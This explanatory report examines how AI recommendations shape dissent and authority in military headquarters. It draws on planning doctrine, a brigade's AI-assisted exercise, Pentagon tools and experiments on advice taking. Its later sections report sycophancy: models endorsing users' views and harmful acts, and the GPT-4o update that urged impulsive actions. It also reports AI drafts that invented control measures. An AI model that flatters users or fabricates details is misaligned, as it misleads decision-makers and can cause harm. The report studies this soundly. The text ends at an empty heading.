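# How AI recommendations affect hierarchy, dissent and authority in military headquarters

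## How does a military headquarters reach a decision, and where does AI enter?

A military headquarters is the organisation through which a commander directs a force. Its members gather information, work out what the force could do, present the options to the commander and turn the commander's choice into written orders. Most are staff officers, who do this work for a commander but do not command. Since late 2025 many staff officers, especially in the United States, have done part of this work with language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) and other software that sorts intelligence, drafts orders and compares plans.

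People of unequal rank also disagree within a staff. An operations officer may want to attack tonight while a logistics captain thinks the fuel will arrive too late. Whether the captain speaks up, and whether the commander listens, depends on rank and on who has the facts. These exchanges now include AI recommendations, meaning any machine-generated assessments, rankings or draft plans that someone puts forward as a reason to act. Researchers have hardly studied how such recommendations affect these exchanges in working headquarters. Much of the evidence comes from laboratories, hospitals and offices, and some of it applies to headquarters better than the rest.

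### Who sits in the room

The commander has the right to decide and answers for the result. Below the commander, the chief of staff (in smaller units, the executive officer) runs the staff and is usually the commander's closest adviser. The U.S. Army's 1997 manual *Staff Organization and Operations* divided the rest of the staff into coordinating, special and personal groups, and this structure has changed little. The coordinating sections are numbered: 1 for personnel, 2 for intelligence, 3 for operations, 4 for logistics, and higher numbers for plans and other work. A letter before the number shows the level, so an S2 is the intelligence section of a brigade and a J2 is that of a command that joins several services. Special staff are specialists such as engineers. Personal staff, including the lawyer and the chaplain, have direct access to the commander.

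Junior planners, mostly captains and majors, work under the section chiefs. They do the measuring and drafting, and they often know a given detail better than anyone above them. In a division, the level above a brigade, some plan well ahead in a plans cell, while others refine the plan day by day in a "future operations" cell.

### Seven steps, and where an objection fits

The US Army plans through a sequence of steps called the military decision-making process. Its *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026) still treats this as the primary planning process for division staffs. In this process, a "course of action" is one complete option for carrying out the mission.

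| Step | What the staff does | Usual opening for an objection |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of mission | Reads the order from above, sets a timetable, warns subordinate units | A planner can say the timetable is too tight |
| Mission analysis | Lists tasks, limits, assumptions and risks, then briefs the commander | Any section can attack an assumption at the briefing |
| Course of action development | Devises the options | A planner can call an option unworkable or offer another |
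| Course of action analysis | Plays each option through, move by move, against an imagined enemy (the "war game") | Finding faults is the purpose of the exercise |
| Course of action comparison | Scores the options against weighted criteria | Sections can dispute scores, criteria and weights |
| Course of action approval | Recommends one option; the commander accepts, changes or rejects it | Last ordinary chance before the decision |
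| Orders production | Writes, checks and issues the order | Officers can correct errors, but reopening the choice is hard |

Dissent here means a reasoned objection to a plan, made to people who can change it before the decision is final. Nearly all of it therefore has to happen in the first six steps. A section can record its refusal to endorse a paper or plan, which American staffs call a nonconcurrence, but most objections are spoken, at a map or in a briefing.

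The war game and the comparison leave a lot of room for argument, even though they look technical. *ATP 5-0.2-1*, the U.S. Army's reference guide for staffs, offers several ways to run the war game and an example of the decision matrix, the table that holds the scores. A northern route might score 3 for speed and 1 for supply, and a southern route 1 for speed and 3 for supply. North wins by seven points to five if speed counts double, and south wins by the same margin if supply does. Whoever sets the weights has therefore largely chosen the route. The weights are also easy to get wrong. In April 2016 the Army amended *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) to correct errors in its guidance on how to weight criteria.

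Staffs seldom have enough time for all this. Under the Army's one-third/two-thirds rule, a headquarters may use only a third of the time before an operation for its own planning and must leave the rest to the units below, so a brigade with 72 hours' notice has 24 hours to plan. *Military Decisionmaking Process*, an Army handbook of lessons from deployed units and training centres, records that units short of time often leave out steps. Each omitted step removes one of the openings in the table. This is a fair argument for AI in a headquarters, because a tool that saves hours of typing may give the staff time for a war game it would otherwise skip.

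### Who decides on paper and who decides in practice

Under mission command, American commanders are supposed to state the aim and let subordinates choose how to achieve it. A brigade commander might tell a battalion to keep the enemy off a bridge until dawn and let the battalion commander decide where to dig in. *ADP 5-0* (2012), an Army manual on operations, makes mutual trust and shared understanding a condition of mission command. It assigns the staff to help commanders understand situations and make and carry out decisions.

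Helping someone understand a situation can come close to deciding for them. Researchers who study organisations therefore distinguish formal authority, the right to decide that comes with rank and appointment, from real authority, which is effective control over a decision and often lies with whoever holds the information. Suppose a brigade must cross a river and only the commander may choose the site. An engineer captain who has surveyed the banks reports that only one of the four possible sites will bear the weight of tanks. The commander approves that site and so keeps formal authority, but the captain has in effect made the choice.

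If the commander gets a tool that estimates the strength of river banks from satellite images, the captain's influence over crossings shrinks, or passes to whoever built the tool or knows how to challenge its estimates, even though nobody's rank has changed. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* treats such shifts as a change in the balance between centralised and decentralised command, and writers disagree about whether command will become more or less centralised.

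### What one brigade gave to the machine

*Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026) is one of the few detailed public accounts of a staff that planned with AI. In it, three captains in the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division describe their brigade's rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where Army units rehearse for combat. The staff produced three complete brigade orders in roughly 23 hours each, which kept it within the one-third rule. The captains believe most brigades at the centre are considerably slower.

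The captains open with a scene from the twelfth hour of planning. The lead plans officer put on a headset and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers broke in with details. A transcription tool recorded every word, and thirty minutes later the staff had the first draft of a brigade order in the Army's format, written by an AI tool from the transcript. The captains rate this as their most important use of AI because, in their experience, a commander's meaning gets lost when officers have to rewrite spoken ideas in doctrinal language by hand.

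They used AI in four other ways:

- When the division's order arrived, a tool pulled out the tasks, constraints and deadlines, and the brigade sent its battalions a full warning order within an hour.
- A separate tool prepared a structured draft of the mission analysis.
- Once the plan had taken shape, AI drafted the timelines, warning orders and coordination tables that someone must otherwise rewrite after every change.
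- The executive officer asked a model for awkward questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery scheme if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early, and took them into a staff meeting.

The staff kept AI out of the decisions themselves. The plans officer, the operations officer and the commander built the courses of action by hand at the map. Nobody used AI to set the commander's intent (the statement of what the operation is for), pick the decisive operation, authorise fires, accept risk or sign orders. The staff used AI mostly in the first two steps and the last step in the table above, and the captains do not describe using it to score options against each other.

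In their Modern War Institute article, the three captains report that the drafts contained wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that mark a force's progress), plausible names for control measures that did not exist in the original order, and travel times off by thirty to sixty minutes. In a real order, any of these mistakes could have led a unit to miss a link-up or fire on its own side. The captains write that the section chiefs caught them because they refused to treat AI output as validated.

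This evidence is limited because the captains who introduced the tools also judged the results. They had no comparison brigade, and they give no count of the errors, so an outsider cannot tell how many got past the section chiefs. They used unclassified tools on a good connection, which they say a real enemy would try to cut. They report very little about relations between people in the headquarters, but they remark approvingly that a staff with a structured draft "behaves fundamentally differently" from one that faces empty paragraphs. This suggests that AI could shape an argument even when it has only a minor part in the process, since a draft list of assumptions may determine what the briefing is about, and an assumption missing from the list is harder to challenge than one printed on it.

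Warrior Maven, a defence news site, quotes another officer who drew the same boundary. The officer, named Bell, found AI helpful for mission analysis but "not good for developing courses of action", partly because the models could not understand three-dimensional space. That claim is about particular models and may not stay true for long. Not everyone accepts the boundary. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) recounts that militaries have had computerised decision support since the 1970s, and that such systems can generate, evaluate and rank courses of action. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental language-model system that produces whole courses of action. The Fort Polk staff chose not to use AI to develop courses of action, but another staff with less time or a different commander could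 choose otherwise.

### The tools in use in late 2026

The most widely used tool is GenAI.mil, a web portal that the US Department of Defense (the administration calls it the Department of War) opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. It added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model on 31 August 2026. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than one million users after two months. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported 1.7 million users by the end of August, out of a workforce of 3 million. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure in late September.

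Those numbers are weak evidence about operational planning. The three models on the portal are cleared only for unclassified material, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), and a great deal of military planning is secret. Much of the traffic is probably personnel, contracting and supply paperwork. Still, the portal has reached combat formations. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that streamlines workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps.

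Senior leaders are pressing staff to use AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the whole workforce that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day", referring to a headquarters' regular cycle of meetings and reports. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said team members may not enter the office with a product they have not run through AI at least once, a rule meant to force them to learn the skill. This is a single anonymous remark, and the official may not work in a military headquarters, but it shows a superior requiring staff to consult AI before presenting their work. Another official in the same article warned against overselling the portal, and said that twenty minutes with a commercial model at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems.

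For operations, the main tool is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which merges intelligence and other data streams into one picture for commanders and speeds up the selection of targets. A senior official quoted by Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. Another official credited it with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds such systems in use around the globe at combatant commands, the highest American operational headquarters. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems, the Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Sections that once brought separate sources to a meeting presumably now more often read from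 the same one. Commercial language models run inside Maven. Anthropic's did until a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over limits on military use, and users have since worked with ChatGPT and Grok.

Thunderforge comes closest to the planning process. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, runs it at the Pacific and European Commands with AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The contractor, Scale AI, advertises a 36% cut in planning time on a sponsored page, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. But *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of related material, reports that figure only for mission analysis, one of seven planning steps. It says the output was as good as or better than that of control groups, and attributes the test to an unnamed research organisation. If mission analysis took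 a third of a staff's planning time, a 36% saving there would shorten the whole process by about 12%.

Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that technologists built dozens of trial applications alongside US Transportation Command staff during the Iran war. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*, reports that some early results have fallen short of the hype. The public also knows less than it did about who is in charge. In November 2026 Pentagon spokespersons would not tell Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, who directs the Maven programme. The office that runs Maven is now called the Super Intelligence Office because a September 2026 presidential order has federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead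 of "artificial intelligence".

America's allies are buying similar products. NATO acquired its own version of Maven for its operational command in 2025, and Defense.info's *Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator* describes NATO's interest in adding language models that could generate courses of action on request. In September 2025, Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir that covers planning and targeting. Outsiders can see much less of Chinese headquarters. Lajeunesse and colleagues write that China and Russia have prioritized AI for command and control for several years, but name no system and cite no example of one in use.

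### What AI can do to a staff argument

AI could serve as an extra adviser in the argument between the operations officer who wants to attack tonight and the captain who has doubts about the fuel. If someone asks a model what could go wrong and it lists the fuel convoy among the risks, the captain no longer has to be the first to mention it. The executive officer's questions at Fort Polk worked this way. Lopez promises something similar in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, writing that the portal's users can now get a "first, second and third opinion", and a writer for The Cove, an Australian Army site, imagines a commander paired with an AI that makes up for human fatigue and bias. The benefit depends on the extra opinion being independent, and models trained on much the same text may agree with each other for that reason alone.

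AI could also support one side of an argument. The operations officer arrives with a decision matrix, filled in by a model, in which the night attack scores highest. The captain must now dispute the scores as well as a colleague's judgement, perhaps without knowing what the colleague asked the model or how the model weighted supply. The scores strengthen the operations officer's case, even though the staff may have learned nothing new about the fuel. Wood and colleagues note a common worry that decision-support tools worsen automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. The captain can use AI too, by having a model check the convoy's timetable.

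AI can also replace a person who might have objected. The captain may not be in the room because the fuel estimate now comes from a tool and nobody thought to ask. CSET notes that with Maven, a team of 20 at the XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. Most of those 2,000 presumably never challenged a plan, but any of them might have noticed that something was wrong. Military Strategy Magazine has published the claim that the staff structure inherited from Napoleon's day no longer suits a headquarters with AI. A headquarters can lose this scrutiny even if it cuts no jobs. An officer who writes out an order by hand has to understand it, and may find a gap in it while writing. At Fort Polk, the section chiefs found the inverted phase lines and the invented names. A headquarters with the same drafting tool and fewer section chiefs could have sent those errors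 on to its battalions.

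## Do commanders weigh a machine's advice differently from their staff's?

Psychologists have a simple way to measure how far one person listens to another. In a judge-adviser experiment, one participant (the judge) estimates something, sees an adviser's estimate of the same thing and then gives a final answer. The researchers work out how much of the distance to the adviser's figure the judge has moved, and call the result the weight of advice:

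weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a commander expects a river crossing to take 48 hours and an engineer captain says 72. If the commander then plans on 54 hours, the estimate has moved 6 of the 24 hours toward the captain's, so the captain's advice has a weight of 0.25. Planning on 60 hours gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the commander ignored the captain, and 1 means the commander adopted the captain's number.

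When neither person is more likely to be right, a weight of 0.5 is usually best because the two errors partly cancel. If the crossing really takes 64 hours, the commander's estimate was 16 hours too low and the captain's was 8 hours too high, but their average is only 4 hours too low. Most people stay much closer than this to their own first estimate, even when the advice is free and they are paid for accuracy. The captain's advice deserves more weight than 0.5 if he has surveyed the banks, and less if he is guessing.

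The measure suits estimates of time, fuel or casualties better than a choice between a northern and a southern route. It also requires a first estimate, so it does not apply to a commander who reads the AI's figure before forming a view. Its advantage is that researchers can show everyone the same number and change only its supposed source or how powerful the judge feels.

### Power lowers the weight

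*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) first surveyed 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of whom still had full-time jobs. Participants rated their own power at work, and about four coworkers per participant rated how open that person was to other people's input. Coworkers rated participants who reported more power as slightly less open (a standardised coefficient of −0.12, where 0 would mean no relation). In a second study, 63 undergraduates estimated university tuition fees, and those who felt powerful in their relationships gave a peer's estimates less weight.

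Neither result shows that power was the cause, so the researchers then tried to make some people feel powerful and others powerless. They asked 254 adults online to estimate the value of the coins in three jars. A third of them then wrote about a time when they had power over others, a third about a time when they lacked it, and a third about their recent meals. Everyone then saw another person's estimates and could revise their own. The average weight of advice was 0.19 for those who wrote about having power, 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking it and 0.26 for those who wrote about meals. Feeling powerful seems to have made people less open to advice, while feeling powerless seems to have made little difference.

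In their last study, with 126 undergraduates, See and colleagues used earlier participants' real guesses as advice, so the advice could be wrong. The powerful group again gave it less weight (0.19 against 0.25). Its final estimates of tuition were off by $10,015 on average, against $8,748 for the other group, but this gap could fairly easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.086). The evidence that power makes people listen less is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes their decisions worse. Across the studies, confidence appeared to link power to giving advice less weight. In both experiments, people who felt powerful were surer of their first answers, though those answers were no more accurate than anyone else's.

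An experiment with students suggests that a commander might ignore an expert as readily as an average peer. *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) describes how 199 students estimated people's weight from photographs, with advice from someone who had supposedly scored either in the top 5% of an earlier session or in the middle. Students who had written about having power ignored the expert completely on 56% of their judgements and the average adviser on 53.3%. For students who had written about lacking power, the figures were 6.7% and 31%.

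Tost and colleagues think that powerful people see an expert as a challenge. Powerful students who faced an expert reported feeling more competitive. Those who felt more competitive also felt more confident, and the more confident students changed their estimates less. The students reported these feelings only after giving their final estimates, so the order of events is uncertain. The researchers therefore ran another experiment in which they varied competition directly. They made 202 adults feel powerful, then told half that they would later compete with the adviser and the other half that they would work together. People who expected to compete ignored the expert on 38.7% of judgements, compared with 15.1% for people who expected to cooperate. With average advisers the rate was 36% or 37% either way, so only the people who expected to cooperate listened to experts more than to average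 advisers.

The size of these effects is much less certain than their direction. In another experiment with jars of coins, Tost and colleagues found that powerful participants gave advice a weight of 0.14 and powerless participants 0.63, a gap about five times as wide as the one See and colleagues found with a similar task. Researchers have also questioned the data in several other papers by Gino, who denies wrongdoing. That does not discredit these four experiments, but the result from See and colleagues is the safer guide to how large the effect might be.

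### From a jar of coins to a command post

None of these studies observed commanders making decisions. By randomly assigning students and online participants to feel powerful, experiments can show that the feeling makes ordinary people listen less to advice, which would be hard to establish by observing a real headquarters. But the results don't establish how much a colonel with twenty years' service listens to an intelligence officer.

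The effect may be larger in a headquarters, because writing about power for a few minutes is a weak substitute for being in command, where people stand up when the commander walks in. It could also be smaller, because the advisers in the experiments were strangers who supplied a number on a screen. A commander may have worked with the logistics officer for a year, know which of that officer's past estimates were accurate, and be able to ask how the officer arrived at this one. Commander and staff also share a mission, which puts them closer to the cooperative condition, at least where officers do not treat a briefing as a contest.

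The workplace survey by See and colleagues comes closest to this setting. Its main result was weak, but another was more encouraging. Coworkers who rated someone as a good leader also tended to rate that person as open to advice (a correlation of 0.57). Some of that correlation probably reflects liking, since people tend to rate colleagues they like highly on everything. Still, it counts against the idea that leaders look weak when they change their minds.

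### An adviser that cannot take the job

If powerful people resist experts because they see them as competitors, commanders might be more open to advice from a machine than from a captain on their staff. *The Inevitable Thucydides's Trap?* (Seljeseth, 2018), a doctoral dissertation at BI Norwegian Business School, contains a direct test of this idea.

Seljeseth told students that they had scored well on a leadership questionnaire and would lead one subordinate in a later task. Some learned that they would keep the role whatever happened, and others that the subordinate would replace them if they did worse than the subordinate in an estimation exercise. The exercise was a judge-adviser experiment.

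In the first round, 179 students guessed the number of peas in a glass. Secure leaders gave a stranger's advice a weight of 0.34, and threatened leaders gave it 0.24. A second experiment, with 127 students, varied the adviser's skill. Secure leaders gave more weight to an expert (0.42) than to an average adviser (0.25), but threatened leaders weighted the two almost equally (0.30 and 0.28). The statistical support for that contrast was marginal.

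The third experiment introduced a machine adviser. Seljeseth asked 198 students to forecast share prices and showed them advice from a top performer in an earlier session. Half learned that the performer was a person, and half that it was a computer algorithm. Both groups saw the same advice, which was always correct.

| Leader's position | Weight given to a human expert | Weight given to an algorithm |
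|---|---|---|
| Secure | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Threatened | 0.27 | 0.46 |

With these weights and the 24-hour disagreement about the river crossing, a threatened leader would move about six and a half hours toward a human expert's view and eleven toward an algorithm's. A secure leader would move eight or nine hours toward either, and the small difference could easily be due to chance.

Seljeseth's explanation is that following advice means admitting that the adviser knows better, which weakens a leader whose position is already shaky. A machine has no position in the hierarchy, so following its advice doesn't threaten the leader's standing. She told Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, that "machines are not perceived as competing with them".

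Seljeseth's explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not quite establish it. The human adviser was not a rival either, since the estimates supposedly came from someone in an earlier session who could not have taken anybody's job. The rival was the subordinate, who gave no advice. The students also typed their answers in private cubicles, where no subordinate could see them take the advice. Her explanation can be right only if insecure people dislike being outdone by any human being, even an absent one. Seljeseth did not measure whether her students felt this.

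The leaders may simply have thought that algorithms are good at predicting share prices. Baines, Dalal and colleagues note in their 2024 review, *Advice from artificial intelligence*, that people may see AI advisers as more competent at technical or mathematical tasks and human advisers as better judges of emotion. Threatened leaders also had an added reason to be accurate, because they would lose the role if they scored poorly. But in the second experiment they did not listen to the human expert more than to the average adviser, as they should have if accuracy was all they wanted. This makes Seljeseth's account somewhat more plausible than the simpler one, although it rests on a single task with roughly fifty people in each group.

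The threat in Seljeseth's experiments also differs from the one a commander faces. An operations officer cannot take over a brigade by making a better estimate than its commander, because only a superior can remove the commander. Seljeseth expects that advice from someone of higher rank might have the opposite effect, with insecure leaders following it more. A nervous commander might then follow a tool that division headquarters has endorsed to avoid having to explain ignoring it, though none of these studies tested that.

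An officer usually chooses the question put to an AI and briefs the commander on the answer, so a commander who accepts the recommendation is still deferring to someone in the room. Crediting the advice to the machine may make that easier. Seljeseth suggests that people who want to influence an insecure leader may do better if they present their advice as computer-generated. In a headquarters, that would give officers a reason to pass their own opinions through a model, and the commander would have trouble telling how much of the judgement was the model's.

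Her dissertation also includes a field study of real leaders and their followers. Leaders who felt their position was threatened thought their followers were less competent, and those followers were more likely to think speaking up was pointless. The study did not involve AI, but it suggests that the pattern in the human half of the table above is not limited to students or to a task involving peas. It also suggests that an insecure commander may turn to a machine partly because the staff seems less able.

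### Does the word "algorithm" carry weight by itself?

Early research on this question, which predates chatbots, produced conflicting results. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often chose a human forecaster instead, even after seeing the algorithm do better overall. They called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave the same number more weight when they believed an algorithm had produced it, which they called algorithm appreciation. They also found an exception that is relevant to a headquarters. Professionals working in national security gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result.

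The two findings are compatible, since many people trust an algorithm until they see it fail. Baines and colleagues, who coded 120 articles on AI advice, treat people's responses as depending on the fit between the adviser, the person deciding and the situation, rather than sorting people into the averse and the appreciative. It also matters whether the machine advises or decides. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) examines choices between algorithms and people as decision-makers, where accepting the algorithm means giving up control. A commander who asks for advice gives up no formal authority, so one who is reluctant to let a machine decide may still be willing to consider its advice.

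*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the newest evidence, comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had attended university and were no older than 25. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from a teammate, described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some learned that the teammate had undergone extensive testing and training for the task, others that testing was still under way. The recommendation was wrong in half of the conditions.

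The cadets switched about as often after advice from an AI (6.5% of the time) as after advice from a human analyst (6.1%), and the difference was not statistically significant. They switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5%) than when it was described as still in trials (4.6%). The public switched more often than the cadets, but was little affected by whether the adviser was human or how well it had been tested. The cadets, whose positions were not under threat, treated the machine much as they treated a person, as Seljeseth's secure leaders did.

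Kahn and colleagues mainly studied automation bias, which they measured as switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, this happened in 3.9% of the cadets' AI trials and 9% of the public's. When the researchers counted only the trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. They suspect that West Point's teaching about AI partly explains the difference, but they do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. Also, the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI's mistakes were much more familiar. The researchers argue that the comparison still holds because the aircraft did not change, but the cadets' greater wariness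 could come partly from the later date.

The paper's other headline figure probably overstates by a good deal how often cadets refuse correct AI advice. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not help them to accept good advice. But 44.4% is 229 of 516 trials, and only about half of those 516 can have included correct advice, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine-tenths of it. The figure more likely results from how the paper defines following advice. Participants "followed" advice only if they switched to it, so a cadet who had already named the aircraft correctly, and kept that answer when the AI agreed, seems to count as rejecting the advice.

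Rejecting a machine's correct advice can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

Cadets are a better stand-in for commanders than business students, because some cadets will go on to command. But these cadets were about 22 years old, had no staff and judged silhouettes one at a time. The experiment also could not capture the trust that builds over months of using a tool that is nearly always right. An older review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies. A commander may therefore check a planning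 tool carefully in the first month, while it still makes mistakes, but hardly check it after a year of accurate results.

### When the commander asks the chatbot

Most of this research treats the adviser as a source of numbers, but staff officers also notice whom the commander consults. Spassova and Palmeira (2026), in *Offended by the algorithm*, studied how human advisers react when a client takes the same question to an AI.

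*Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) describes four experiments with roughly 180 to 300 adults in each. People with real experience of advising took part in the first, and members of the public imagined themselves as advisers in the other three. In one scenario, a financial adviser made a recommendation and then learned that the client had also consulted either another human adviser or an AI system. Participants' motivation to keep working with the client dropped more when the client had consulted the AI than when the client had consulted another person. They also rated the AI user as less competent and less warm. The results were much the same when the client had used the AI only for background information.

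*Revealed*, published by Spassova's own university, Monash, attributes the reaction to insult. Advisers considered AI far inferior to themselves and felt demeaned when a client put them in the same category. The comparison with staff officers is weaker in one scenario, where a travel agent spends an hour with a client who then books the trip through another agent, human or AI. The travel agent loses a sale as well as some dignity, but a staff officer loses no sale when a commander checks an estimate.

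Some commanders consult chatbots themselves. In October 2025 Major General William Taylor, who led the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he was using one to work on how he makes decisions, and that "Chat and I" had become "really close lately". Business Insider reported the remark, and the coverage described his own habits but not his staff's reaction. The captains at Fort Polk approved when their executive officer put a model's questions to the staff, but they had brought in the tools themselves and were unlikely to take offence.

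Suppose the commander hears the engineer captain's estimate of 72 hours, asks a chatbot and returns with 55. The captain cannot drop the commander as a travel agent might drop a client, and will go on producing estimates. But the captain can withhold effort that nobody ordered, such as driving out to look at another crossing site or mentioning a doubt about the bridging equipment. If Spassova and Palmeira's result applies to military staffs, officers could volunteer less when their commander checks their work against a machine. The commander would be unlikely to notice, because the required work would still arrive on time.

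Whether this effect carries over depends on how normal the practice is. Advisers felt insulted because they believed AI was a much worse adviser, and officers whose superiors tell them to run every product through AI may see a second check as routine. Spassova doubts that the effect will fade much with time. She told Monash University that advisers' jobs are at stake, and that better AI may make them question their own value. She also expects the effect to be weaker between people who have worked together for a long time, as many commanders and their staffs have, though a newly arrived captain has not.

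For now, she advises clients not to tell their advisers that they have consulted an AI. Hiding this would be dangerous in a headquarters. The chatbot's answer may not take account of the survey of the river banks, and it may be biased towards what the commander's question implied. The captain could point out either problem, but only after learning that the 55 hours came from the chatbot. A commander who doesn't mention the chatbot spares the captain's feelings, but the captain then has to argue with a number that seems to be the commander's own.

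## Can AI lend false authority to the option a commander already prefers?

The chatbot's estimate of 55 hours for the river crossing might have been low simply because the commander's question invited a low number. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what its user appears to believe or want. It could be especially harmful in a headquarters, because officers may pass the model's agreement on to others as analysis.

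### How a preference comes back as a finding

A hypothetical brigade must choose between a faster northern route and a southern route that is easier to supply. Early in the planning, the colonel looks at the map and says the northern route looks right. The plans officer, who has to prepare a briefing by evening, asks a model to write the case for the north. The model produces two fluent pages on road quality and surprise, and mentions the fuel problem only near the end, next to a suggested fix. The officer summarizes this on a slide headed "AI-assisted analysis supports northern route". The colonel takes the slide as independent support from both the staff and the AI, and becomes more confident in the northern route, although nobody has tested that view.

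Nobody in this story has lied. The model has not even been sycophantic in the strict sense, since the officer asked for one side of the argument and got it. The slide is misleading because it leaves out the question. The officer could have typed either of these prompts:

- "The commander intends to take the northern route. Explain why it is the best option and draft the briefing points."
- "Compare the northern and southern routes for this mission. Give the strongest reason to reject each one, and list the facts that would change your answer."

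With the first prompt, the officer treats the choice as made and asks for reasons to support it. With the second, the officer leaves the choice open and asks the model to look for faults in both routes. Sycophancy becomes a problem if the officer uses the second prompt but adds that the commander is leaning north. That remark could bias the comparison toward the northern route, and the officer may never notice.

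A colonel's preference for a route is evidence in its favor, since colonels know about routes, but the colonel has already taken it into account. If the model's recommendation also reflects that preference, and the colonel then gives weight to the recommendation, the colonel counts the same hunch twice.

### Why models tend to agree

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further on human judgements. People rate or compare the model's answers, and the training makes it give more answers of the kind they prefer. The Asser Institute, a research centre that works on international law, notes that people rate answers more highly when these match their own beliefs. The training therefore rewards agreement as well as accuracy, and a rater who doesn't know the right answer cannot tell whether an answer is accurate or only matches what they believe.

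OpenAI accidentally demonstrated this with an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, which it released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model validated users' doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra training signal. In a statement quoted in techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong*, it said this may have "weakened the influence" of the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* points out that OpenAI did not test specifically for sycophancy before release.

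### Eleven models and the people who asked them for advice

The best-known measurement comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues), published in the journal *Science* in March 2026. The study gave 11 models a total of 11,587 requests for advice, accounts of quarrels and statements about harmful acts. On the general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of cases, while the average model did so in about 87%. That is a gap of 48 percentage points, which the paper describes as "48% higher". The technology news site The Decoder also reads the paper's chart as showing percentage points.

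The quarrels came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also approved of statements about harmful acts, including forging a supervisor's signature, 47% of the time.

The rates for general advice and harmful acts count only answers that took a clear side, and most did not. For a typical model, just 885 of the 3,027 answers to general requests explicitly approved or disapproved. Among the answers that did take a side, the split was lopsided.

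Cheng and colleagues also measured how a model's agreement affects people. They had 800 adults discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds of chat. Those whose model endorsed their behaviour rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those whose model did not, and were about 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated their model's answers higher and were more inclined to use it again.

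In another experiment, 801 people read replies that the researchers attributed either to a person or to an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery swayed their judgement about as much as the supposed person's did. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. So a commander who is sceptical of models and knows that a slide came from one may still come away more confident.

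The study is weaker evidence about how a model compares with a commander's staff. Its questions concerned personal conduct, which people may defend more strongly than a choice of route. The human answers came from strangers online, who lose nothing by telling someone they are wrong, whereas a captain may lose a lot by telling a colonel so. A captain's answers could therefore be much closer to the model's than the strangers' were.

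### How the newest models score

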